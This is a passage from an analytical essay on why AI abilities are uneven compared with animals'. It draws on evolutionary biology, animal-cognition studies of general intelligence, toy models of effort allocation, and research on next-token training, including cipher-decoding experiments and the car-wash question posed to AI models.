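3. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, then from rewards on sets of problems and from tests of which version users prefer. Failure at one task is not fatal.

Karpathy concludes that animals face much more pressure than models to be generally capable, and that a model's strengths and weaknesses depend on the details of its training data and tasks. He describes animals as "min-max optimized", meaning that selection minimises their largest loss or, equivalently, raises their lowest score.

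His example of a model's weakness is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which earlier language models often got wrong. This is weak support for the argument, because a simpler explanation is that language models take in text as words and word fragments, so they do not directly receive the letters they have to count.

The third premise is broadly right about ordinary training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that frequent or easy examples can dominate the average, so a model can improve its average score while remaining poor at something rare. Developers also choose many of the tasks. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy writes that abilities spike around subjects where a program can check the answers.

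Commercial competition might make up for some of this. In a Hacker News discussion of *The space of minds* (2025), one commenter noted that companies improve their models over months, while animals evolve over generations, and wondered whether user testing would gradually cover more unusual cases. But faster improvement helps only if the tests detect the failures, and a preference test gives little weight to failures that few users encounter.

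The conclusion about animals is also open to doubt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every intelligent system has blind spots that depend on its structure and history. People learn language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, have very small working memories and cannot sense electric fields in water. Karpathy himself accepts in the *Year in Review* that human intelligence is jagged in its own way. The argument is therefore more plausible if it covers only the tasks an animal's ancestors regularly faced.

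### Whether failure at any task kills

The second premise is the weakest. A rabbit that loses a chase with a fox dies, while the fox only misses a meal if it loses. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, called this the life–dinner principle and suggested that prey may evolve faster than predators because selection on them is stronger. A fox that often fails will eventually starve, but it may have cubs first. Selection on a fox's hunting therefore depends more on its average success than on any single chase.

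Even a fatal failure may have little influence on evolution if the test is rare. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled how much longer an animal would live if it did slightly better in these encounters. For prey, the proportional gain in lifespan for each unit by which the success rate of attacks falls is

*a* ÷ (*mR* + *ap*).

Here *a* is how often each predator attacks, *p* is the share of attacks that succeed, *m* is the prey's death rate from other causes, and *R* is the number of prey per predator. Suppose *a* and *m* are both 1 and half of all attacks succeed. If prey and predators are equally numerous, a prey animal that lowers its attackers' success rate by one percentage point lives about 0.67% longer. With ten prey per predator, it lives only 0.10% longer, because each animal is attacked less often and usually dies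 of something else.

For a predator that is moderately sensitive to starvation (0.1 in the same units) and has the same death rate from other causes, one more percentage point of hunting success adds about 0.33%. Selection is therefore stronger on the prey when predator and prey are equally common. When prey are ten times as common, selection is stronger on the predator, even though only the prey dies from losing a single encounter. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds only if all else is equal, and that other factors override it surprisingly easily.

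Animals can also remain poor at tasks where mistakes do them serious harm. Dawkins and Krebs give the example of birds that are very good at detecting cuckoo eggs in their nests but very bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings.

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with two levels, in which a slow but reliable outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a faster inner learning process. An animal can learn from pain or hunger many times in one life, so evolution does not have to select for each skill separately. It only has to favor animals whose way of learning works well enough overall, which is a much looser requirement than competence at every task.

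Bad results count for more in natural selection than in an ordinary average. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) explain in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that gains and losses can add up within a lifetime, but reproduction multiplies across generations. Suppose one lineage doubles in good generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, while another grows by 10% in both. If good and bad generations alternate, the first lineage has the higher average growth factor, 1.2 against 1.1, but every two generations it shrinks to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its size, while the steadier lineage grows to 1.21 times its size.

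The right measure here is the geometric mean, which favours steady performers when conditions are unpredictable. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* describes the same trade-off in flowering plants. Generalists give up some average success for less variation, while stable conditions favour specialists. Selecting on the geometric mean falls between rewarding the average result and rewarding the worst one.

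### Splitting effort between two tasks

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, makes these differences easier to compare. A system splits one unit of effort between two tasks, and its skill at each task is the square root of the effort it spends there. Returns therefore diminish, and raising its skill at one task from 0.5 to 1 means increasing the effort spent there from a quarter of the unit to the whole unit.

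Suppose first that the regime rewards a weighted average of skill on two tasks, with a weight of 0.8 on task 1 and 0.2 on task 2. A little extra effort on a task raises the average in proportion to the task's weight divided by the current skill on that task. At the best split of effort, this gain is the same for both tasks, since otherwise moving some effort from one to the other would raise the average. The skills are therefore in the same ratio as the weights, 4 to 1, which gives skills of 0.97 and 0.24.

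If the regime rewards only the worst score, effort spent improving the better skill is wasted. The best split of effort is therefore half and half, which puts both skills at 0.71.

Selection gives a third result when every failure is fatal. Suppose an animal faces eight tests of task 1 and two of task 2, and must pass all ten to survive. If its skill at each task is its chance of passing one test of that task, its chance of survival is its skill at task 1 raised to the eighth power, multiplied by its skill at task 2 squared. This is highest when the animal puts 80% of its effort into task 1 and 20% into task 2.

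| What the regime rewards | Skill at task 1 | Skill at task 2 | Weighted average | Chance of passing all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 4.6% |
| Survival of all ten tests | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| Worst score | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.1% |

The animal with perfectly even skills is the least likely to survive, because it is mediocre at the test it faces most often. Karpathy's second premise therefore would not support his min-max description, in which an animal is judged by its worst score, even if the premise were true. Fatal tests make the profile more even than averaging does, but the more frequent task still gets more of the effort. Min-max better describes an opponent that finds an animal's weakest skill and attacks it every time. Karpathy also mentions hostile opponents, which support his argument better than the risk of death does.

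Rewarding the average score can also produce an even profile. If both tasks have a weight of 0.5, it gives 0.71 on each, the same result as rewarding the worst score.

Developers can choose the rule when they train a language model. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained a small model on three kinds of puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty. The standard method draws all nine tasks equally often, while theirs gives more training to tasks with low scores or slow improvement. At the strongest setting they reported, the lowest of the nine scores was 16 percentage points higher than with the standard method. But increasing the emphasis on weak tasks also lowered the average score, which is the same trade-off as in the table.

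When Ramesh and colleagues rewarded only the worst score in a run with three tasks, the program put almost all the training into whichever task was currently worst and nearly ignored an arithmetic puzzle for long periods. This problem doesn't arise in the simple model, where the system goes straight to the best split. A real training program has to find that split step by step and can overshoot.

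### Effort that helps with every task

So far, effort on one task has not helped the other. Suppose the system can also spend effort on shared machinery, such as better memory or a habit of checking its work, which passes a fraction *t* of that effort to every task. With *n* tasks, one unit of effort spent this way delivers *nt* units in total, compared with 1 unit when spent directly on a single task. Shared machinery therefore gives a larger total when *t* exceeds 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.1 for ten.

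The threshold is the same whether the regime rewards the average or the worst score, but above it the two rules can lead to different amounts of shared effort. The results below use the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Fraction passed to each task (*t*) | Skills if the average is rewarded | Skills if the worst score is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.97 and 0.24 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 and 0.36 | 0.77 and 0.77 |
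| 0.7 | 0.93 and 0.54 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.89 |

Under the worst-score rule, the system puts all its effort into shared machinery as soon as *t* passes 0.5. Under the average rule, it still puts some effort directly into task 1 until *t* reaches 0.8, the weight of that task. From then on, the two rules produce identical skills. An even profile can therefore come from harsh selection or from strong transfer, and someone who sees only the profile cannot tell which.

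An uneven profile is also ambiguous, because a system that relies entirely on shared machinery can have one even when both tasks count equally in selection. For example, if the machinery passes on 0.9 of the effort to one task and 0.2 to the other, the system's skills are 0.95 and 0.45.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) develop a related theory for neural networks. They treat training as a limited amount of adjustment to the network and argue that more progress on one ability leaves less for the others unless the abilities are coupled. Two abilities are positively coupled if changes that improve one also tend to improve the other, and negatively coupled if such changes tend to make the other worse. Their result that concentrated training produces uneven abilities is less informative than it sounds, because they define an ability's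 share of training by how much each adjustment is expected to change that ability. More usefully, they predict that making a model larger without broadening its training objective will leave some of the unevenness.

Transfer could also replace the premise about death in Karpathy's argument. The threshold of 1/*n* falls as the number of tasks rises, so an animal that faces many tasks benefits from general-purpose machinery even if most failures are survivable. But internet text also covers an enormous number of tasks, so the same reasoning predicts that language models should develop shared machinery. The repaired argument would then need an explanation of why their machinery transfers less well than animals' does.

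One possible explanation for jaggedness is that AI models lack particular abilities that many tasks require. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives this explanation and counts metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own performance, among the missing abilities. A person who is worse than a machine at every step of a long task may still finish it more reliably by noticing mistakes before they build up. In the model's terms, metacognition is shared machinery, so a regime that seldom trains it would leave weaknesses on many tasks, whether or not failure was fatal.

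In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. This can't be true of comparisons between models, because scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Her claim is more convincing about a single model, which may solve a hard problem but fail an easier one that a person would consider similar. Weak transfer between tasks would produce such failures, but rare testing could too. To find out which is responsible, researchers would have to change how often a task comes up, or train the model on a neighbouring task, while keeping the rest of the regime the same.

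## What natural selection produced in animals and people

Burkart and colleagues call general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. A mental mechanism for one recurring problem, such as spotting a hawk, can work with little brain tissue and almost no learning. A general ability to learn and reason seems to need much more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. It also helps an animal survive only after the animal has used it to learn a useful skill, which takes time and may fail. On this reasoning, natural selection should have kept adding specialised mechanisms without ever producing a general ability. Yet people learn algebra and chess, which their distant ancestors never needed, and researchers have found signs of a general factor in several other species. The strength of these signs matters for Karpathy's argument, which assumes that evolution makes animals generally capable.

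### The case for specialised mechanisms

A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem. In the strict sense that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1983, a module works quickly and automatically, develops without teaching, and is unaffected by knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. Optical illusions are the standard example of this last property, since two lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and knows they are the same length.

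The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that specialised mechanisms make up much of the minds of humans and other animals. When a problem that affects survival recurs in much the same form, selection favours a fast, dependable inborn solution. Birds that store food need to remember where they hid it, and selection can give them an excellent memory for places without improving their general thinking. Such solutions can be very rigid. A digging wasp measures the hole where it will leave a larva with its prey, and if anything interrupts the sequence of movements, the wasp starts again from the beginning.

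Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind without inborn guidance would not work. An animal that chooses among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, far too many to try. An animal that falls ill has seen, heard and tasted many things that day, and it can't safely test which of them was responsible. In practice, animals associate nausea with tastes much more readily than with sounds.

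These examples show that learning needs guidance, as the no-free-lunch theorem also implies, but the guidance doesn't have to specify most of what is learned. A tendency to link illness to tastes does not specify which food to avoid, so it is useful in any habitat. Burkart and colleagues also question whether evolution can add modules so easily. Researchers have rarely matched a specialised behaviour to a separate part of the nervous system, even in invertebrates, and new abilities mostly seem to reuse existing tissue.

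A skill that looks like a module may be a product of general learning. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which are inborn, from secondary modules, which an animal learns and practises until they become automatic. A kitten's tendency to pounce on small moving objects is primary. Seeing a stick as a possible tool is secondary, because chimpanzees from communities that use tools do it and genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. Adults perform both kinds of skill equally fast and with equally little effort, so researchers can't use speed or effort to distinguish them. A better test is to let a young animal grow up with another species or population and see whose behaviour it acquires. Young macaques, for example, make peace after a fight more or less readily depending on whom they grow up with.

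Secondary modules make a general factor harder to detect. Suppose two equally quick chimpanzees grow up in different groups, and one practises using tools while the other practises following human gestures. Each will do well on tests of the skill it practised and badly on tests of the other, although both used the same general ability to learn. Tests can also suggest a general factor that doesn't exist. If every test requires an animal to learn which cue leads to food, the scores may correlate simply because some animals learn such associations faster.

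### General factors within a species

Mice have given the most consistent results. Researchers usually test them on five learning tasks, such as getting through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variance in repeated experiments with mice. The share for people is similar, about 40%, but people usually take more tests. With five tests, a share of 38% to 43% requires an average correlation between tests of only 0.22 to 0.29. With ten tests, a share of 40% requires 0.33.

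Small samples also produce a large first component by chance. The table shows four of the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, with an estimate of the share of variance the first component would typically explain if the tasks were unrelated.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Share of the first factor | Typical share if tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | 24% |
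| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 31% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 33% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% | 37% |

The mouse result is well above chance, but the bird results are not clearly above it. The evidence includes the signs of the loadings as well as the size of the first factor, since unrelated tasks would seldom all have positive loadings.

Researchers can do experiments on mice that would be impossible with people. Burkart and colleagues report that training the working memory of mice raised their general performance, largely by improving their ability to ignore distractions. Exposing young mice to many new environments made them explore more but did not raise their general performance, even though mice that explore more tend to perform better. The training result is good evidence that many tasks share a process. That process might be specific to learning, because the standard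 tasks all involve learning. However, in a sample of 26 mice, the general factor also predicted success on two tests of reasoning.

The evidence from primates is more limited. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) on 11 tasks. They found a general factor and no narrower ones, but the sample was too small and had too many missing scores to rule out narrower factors.

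Results for chimpanzees depend on the method of analysis. Burkart and colleagues report that Herrmann and colleagues sorted 15 tasks into categories in advance and found two factors in 106 chimpanzees, neither of them general. Hopkins and colleagues used 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of that set, did not sort them in advance, and reported a general factor in 99 chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues also found no general factor in 105 two-year-old children. Either their method is poor at detecting one, or the factor has not yet developed at that age, as mutualism would predict.

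Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, showed how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. They raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks, including learning colours, remembering positions and reaching around a transparent barrier. Together, the nine tasks produced no significant factor. The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen sets produced a significant factor, which explained 28% to 35% of the variance, so a study that used only one of those sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

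Leaving out a single task also changed the result for pigeons. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 of them on learning associations, remembering a picture, adapting when the rewarded choice changed, and reacting quickly. Analyzing all four tasks gave two components, neither of which had positive loadings for every task. Without the reaction task, the other three all had positive loadings on the first component. The researchers had reason to doubt the reaction task because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But the birds' ages, which ranged from 1 to 18 years, also influenced the results.

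In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals, so that their result wouldn't depend on any single set of tasks. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also criticise the field's reliance on principal components and similar methods, which can give spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly. The percentage of variance explained by a first component can make weak correlations look strong. If five tasks all correlate at 0.185, the first component explains 35% of the variance, which sounds close to the human figure, but performance on any one task accounts for only about 3% of the variance in performance on another.

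The underlying correlations could be higher than 0.185, because noise in the tests lowers the correlations between them. If animals' scores on two attempts at the same test correlate at only 0.5, an underlying correlation of 0.37 between two such tests would appear as 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.185. This much noise is plausible, since van Horik and colleagues found little consistency even between similar tasks. Researchers will need to test each ability several times in the same animals to find out how general animal abilities are.

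### Differences between species

Comparisons between species give a larger general factor. Burkart and colleagues describe a study in which Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species using published reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and feeding on hidden food. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it.

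In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues suspect that such reports can rise together for reasons other than intelligence. If every monkey invents something once a year and deceives another monkey once a year, a group of 40 will provide four times as many examples of each as a group of 10. Species that live in large groups will then seem both more inventive and more deceptive, even if their members are no cleverer.

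Experiments on captive animals avoid this problem. Deaner and colleagues analysed nine kinds of experiment on 24 kinds of primate and also found a strong general factor that correlated with brain size. Their sample ranged from lemurs and their relatives to great apes, and a wide spread in overall ability strengthens correlations, as it does among language models. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed the performance of 99 monkeys and apes from seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Four of the seven species were great apes, which may be so similar in overall ability that their specialised abilities account for most of the differences between them.

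### Whether selection can act on a general factor

More fundamentally, Shuker and colleagues regard the general factor as a statistical abstraction, so finding one in a species does not show that the species has a trait called general intelligence, or that evolution favoured it. Two other commentaries on the article by Burkart and colleagues explain how mental abilities could be correlated without such a trait. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that a harmful mutation affecting several mental abilities will usually make all of them worse. They add that selection cannot act directly on a statistical factor. Franck Ramus argues that even a mind made entirely of modules would show positive correlations between abilities, because the modules depend on many of the same genes and brain properties.

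Burkart and colleagues reply that selection can act on a property that emerges from many processes, because an animal's survival depends on how well those processes work together. Running speed, for example, depends on the heart, lungs and legs rather than a single organ, but selection can still act on it because foxes catch the slower rabbits. The reply is convincing for an animal's overall ability but less so for the general factor, which describes how the members of a group differ. If selection improved every mouse equally on every task, overall ability would rise but the correlations between tasks would stay the same. The strength of the general factor is therefore not evidence for or against past selection for general ability.

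If poor health or harmful mutations cause the correlations between abilities, inborn abilities should correlate as strongly as learned ones, but if a general ability to learn and reason causes them, inborn abilities should correlate less. In 43 mice, the general factor was unrelated to direct measures of fear, movement and physical condition, which makes it less likely that poor health is the whole explanation.

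If a general factor is an inevitable result of having a brain, every species with a brain should have one, so another test is to look for a species without one. *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish* (Aellen, Burkart and Bshary, 2022) tested wild-caught cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, and found no general factor. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) reanalysed the results with equal weight on each task and found that a general factor's share of the variance did not differ significantly from its share in 12 other groups of animals. This does not establish that the fish have a general factor, because imprecise estimates often fail to differ significantly even when the true values are far apart. Cleaner wrasse may lack a general factor, but the evidence is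 not yet strong enough to say so.

### Unpredictable environments and learning from others

If some animals have a general ability, its benefits must have outweighed its drawbacks. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal cope with new or unpredictable conditions, where an inborn solution might be wrong. Larger-brained species of birds and primates innovate more. Researchers have also found that larger-brained species of birds, mammals, reptiles, amphibians and fish have been better at establishing themselves in new places.

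But almost any animal would benefit from a better memory or faster learning, and most species have not evolved large brains. Burkart and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on the drawbacks. A large brain takes a lot of energy and slows an animal's development, so a species can evolve one only if its adults have a good chance of surviving. The benefits to individuals are also uncertain. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that wild birds with better general performance had less success raising chicks until they left the nest.

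Burkart and colleagues favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that learning from others allows the benefits of a large brain to outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger brain reduces an animal's offspring by 5% but enables it to learn a skill that adds 20%. If the animal has to discover the skill alone and succeeds one time in ten, the skill adds only 2% on average, which is less than the 5% loss, so selection works against the larger brain. Selection favours the larger brain if the animal can watch its mother and succeeds four times in five, because the average gain is then 16%.

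Andrew Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, objects that copying may make thinking less necessary. Chimpanzees crack nuts with tools only in far West Africa, which suggests that few could invent the technique, but in experiments, chimpanzees that had never seen nut-cracking learned it by watching. Once one individual has invented a technique, others can use it without being clever enough to invent it themselves. Human children even copy steps that visibly do nothing.

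Burkart and colleagues agree that their hypothesis explains what enables general intelligence to evolve, not what makes it useful. The benefit could be flexibility in unpredictable environments, so the cultural and buffer hypotheses are compatible. They also argue that learning from others usually involves learning alone. A young animal may notice a nut because its mother is handling one, but it must then practise for a long time. This answers part of Whiten's objection, since selection for better social learning would also improve individual learning. But practising a known technique requires much less reasoning than inventing one. Innovation and social learning are correlated across primates, as the cultural hypothesis predicts, but much of the evidence comes from published reports that Shuker and colleagues distrust.

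The octopus is a difficult case for the cultural hypothesis. Most octopuses live alone, die young, and have no contact with their parents' generation, yet they use tools, play, and recognise individual people. The buffer hypothesis can explain this more easily, because it does not require teachers. Burkart and colleagues accept the octopus as an apparent exception and suggest that exploration may bring it unusually large rewards or low risks. They also point out that researchers have not established whether its intelligence is general. An animal can have several impressive abilities that evolved separately, so researchers would need to give many octopuses a varied set of tests to see whether the same individuals do well on all of them.

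### Moravec's paradox

The history of selection also affects which tasks people find easy. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was very hard. He argued that this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, arose because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only very recently. The older abilities therefore run on highly developed machinery that people are unaware of, while abstract reasoning is slow and takes conscious effort.

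The effort people feel is a poor measure of how much computation a task requires. Most people find it hard to multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, although it needs only four single-digit multiplications and a few additions. Recognising a friend across a street feels effortless, but the brain has to combine signals that start in about 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye and allow for distance, lighting and the angle of the face.

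Abilities that evolution has shaped for a very long time usually feel easy to people, as the paradox suggests, but the ease of a task is weaker evidence that the ability is old. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to build a mechanism for reading, yet practised readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Reading is what Burkart and colleagues call a secondary module, and it shows that years of practice can make a skill feel as easy as an inborn one.

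Moravec's examples were also a selective sample. People notice tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines, or the reverse, because the contrast is surprising. Tasks that are easy for both, such as adding 2 and 2, or hard for both, such as predicting the weather a month ahead, attract less notice. To measure how closely the ease of a task for people is related to the evolutionary age of the abilities it uses, researchers would need a broad list of tasks chosen without regard to how people and machines compare on them, and an independent estimate of how long selection had worked on each ability.

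### How even evolved abilities are

Animals can have a general factor and still have uneven abilities, because all members of a group can share the same strengths and weaknesses. If every bird of one species had a superb memory for places and a poor one for sounds, the birds that remembered places best could still be the ones that remembered sounds best. For the same reason, the stronger correlations between abilities in language models do not mean that the models' abilities are more even than those of animals.

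A species can be much better at some mental abilities than at others. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* (Salwiczek, Pretot and colleagues, 2012) tested fish and primates on a complex foraging task based on how cleaner wrasse deal with the fish they clean, and the adult wrasse did best. Aellen and colleagues report that cleaner wrasse also match primates at counting and at waiting for a better reward. But *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* (Bonin, Manrique and Bshary, 2025) reports that the same species failed the early stages of two working memory tests. Some of the difference may reflect how well each test suits a fish. Even so, cleaner wrasse score above chimpanzees on one task and very low on another, a profile as uneven as any that researchers report for AI models.

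Mammals' abilities can be uneven too. Burkart and colleagues note that hyenas' social abilities match those of monkeys with larger brains, but that there is no evidence of comparable ability in other areas. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchin and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on tasks with physical objects. Researchers have tested whether abilities that evolved for one purpose also work for others, and have found that some do, some do in part, and some don't at all.

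People also fail at easy problems. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. In a commentary on the article by Burkart and colleagues, Pennycook and Rand report that about 65% of undergraduates at the University of Waterloo gave the intuitive answer, 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 by itself, so the right answer is 5 cents. The students could surely do the arithmetic, but the intuitive answer came to mind so quickly that most of them didn't check it.

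The premise that evolution produces even ability is therefore too strong, but evolution plausibly sets a minimum for each vital ability. A lineage that is bad enough at finding food, avoiding predators or reproducing dies out, so every living species can do these things well enough in the conditions its ancestors faced. The minimum can be low for one ability and high for another, and it is not guaranteed to hold when conditions change. A strong taste for sugar and fat helped people when food was scarce, but it leads many people to overeat where both are cheap.

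## What training on text produces

In pre-training, a language model learns one task, predicting the next word of a text, whereas natural selection acts on everything that affects an animal's survival. But the model makes trillions of predictions, on almost every subject people write about, so it develops broad abilities, with weak points that partly reflect what is rare in writing.

### The next-word objective

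At each position in a training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (word or word fragment) that actually follows. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty,

L = −Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over every position *t*,

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is its probability given the tokens before it. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000.

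Because the penalties add up, a slight improvement on a common pattern can reduce the total more than near-perfect prediction of a rare one. Suppose one pattern appears 60 times for every appearance of another. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.6 in the common pattern reduces the penalty by 0.26 bits each time, or 15.8 bits over 60 appearances. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 in the rare pattern reduces the penalty by only 6.6 bits.

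Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total penalty is lowest when the product of the probabilities is highest. The same rule applied to the animal in the earlier example that had to pass all ten tests. A model that gives almost no chance to something that happens incurs a large penalty, so pre-training penalizes weaknesses more than Karpathy's contrast with animals suggests. Skills are still uneven because some tasks are far more common in text than others. If one task is 60 times as common as another and skill is again the square root of effort, the best split puts 98% of the effort into the common task, which gives a skill of 0.99 in that task and 0.13 in the other.

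The same objective also produces broad ability, because text covers so many subjects. Continuing a chemistry article requires some knowledge of chemistry, and continuing a half-written program requires some understanding of what the program does. Working out what a pronoun refers to helps with novels, court judgments and recipes, so training favours mechanisms that work across many kinds of text. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, as the first single model that could do a wide variety of tasks, including translation and trivia, without being trained for each one.

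However, the objective counts every token equally, although some matter more to people than others. In a medical report of several hundred words, the diagnosis may be a single word. Gwern (2024) notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even small models such as GPT-2 seem to beat people at predicting the next token, yet do much worse on benchmarks and real work. This may be because people are better at predicting the tokens that matter most.

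### Common and rare answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that researchers can predict a system's weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, rely much more on stored seeds than scrub jays do, and have better spatial memory. Similarly, a language model should do better when the task and the answer are common in text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is common. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models cannot do them.

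Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the other measures how common the answer is. If only one answer fits, its frequency makes no difference. Suppose, however, that a model has learned a code imperfectly, so that the right word fits only ten times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in that position, it is ten times as probable. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates the effect of frequency by giving models coded messages that contain no meaningful evidence for any answer, so their responses show which answers are most probable by default.

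The best-known experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is often used to hide spoilers in online forums. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words in each to make a less probable version, and then shuffled the words of that version to make a very improbable one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. The researchers found similar gaps in other tasks.

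| What varied | Task | GPT-4's accuracy, more probable | GPT-4's accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, or into a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. In one example, with a cipher that shifted letters by 13 places, it correctly decoded a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common in internet text, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who counted letters would find 12 no harder than 13. How models divide text into tokens doesn't explain the errors, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test. Difficulty with improbable answers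 is less specific to machines, since people also use context to guess a half-decoded word.

### The effect in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason, with rewards for working through problems to a correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 still decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones, with 92% accuracy on the most probable and 47% on the least.

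The effect of task rarity on accuracy had almost disappeared with o1, partly because it got nearly everything right. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter i, it sorted them more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. Rarity also affected how many tokens o1 used. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but needed far more tokens.

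Evidence from later models is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions improved the decoding of shift ciphers most for the less common shifts. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini set to use little reasoning. The instructions may have helped because they explained what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet. This suggests that those models could follow the general rule but did not always apply it unprompted. A model that can run code can solve these ciphers more easily, because a short program decodes every shift equally well, whatever the message.

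### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that connects developers to many AI models. On the first attempt, 42 advised walking. Over ten further attempts, only 5 were right every time and 33 were never right. Some models gave bad reasons for the correct answer, such as Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which recommended driving because walking burns calories and the food to replace them takes energy to produce. Of the 10,000 people who answered the question, 71.5% chose driving.

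chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, attributes the error to training text that overwhelmingly associates short distances with walking. The explanation is plausible, especially since writers rarely need to mention that a car must be present at its own wash, but it assumes those frequencies instead of measuring them.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how distance affects whether seven models with public weights favour walking or driving. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly after the question, before the model could reason in writing. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash only lowered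 this preference by a roughly constant amount, whereas models that based their choice on the need for the car would favour driving there at every distance. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

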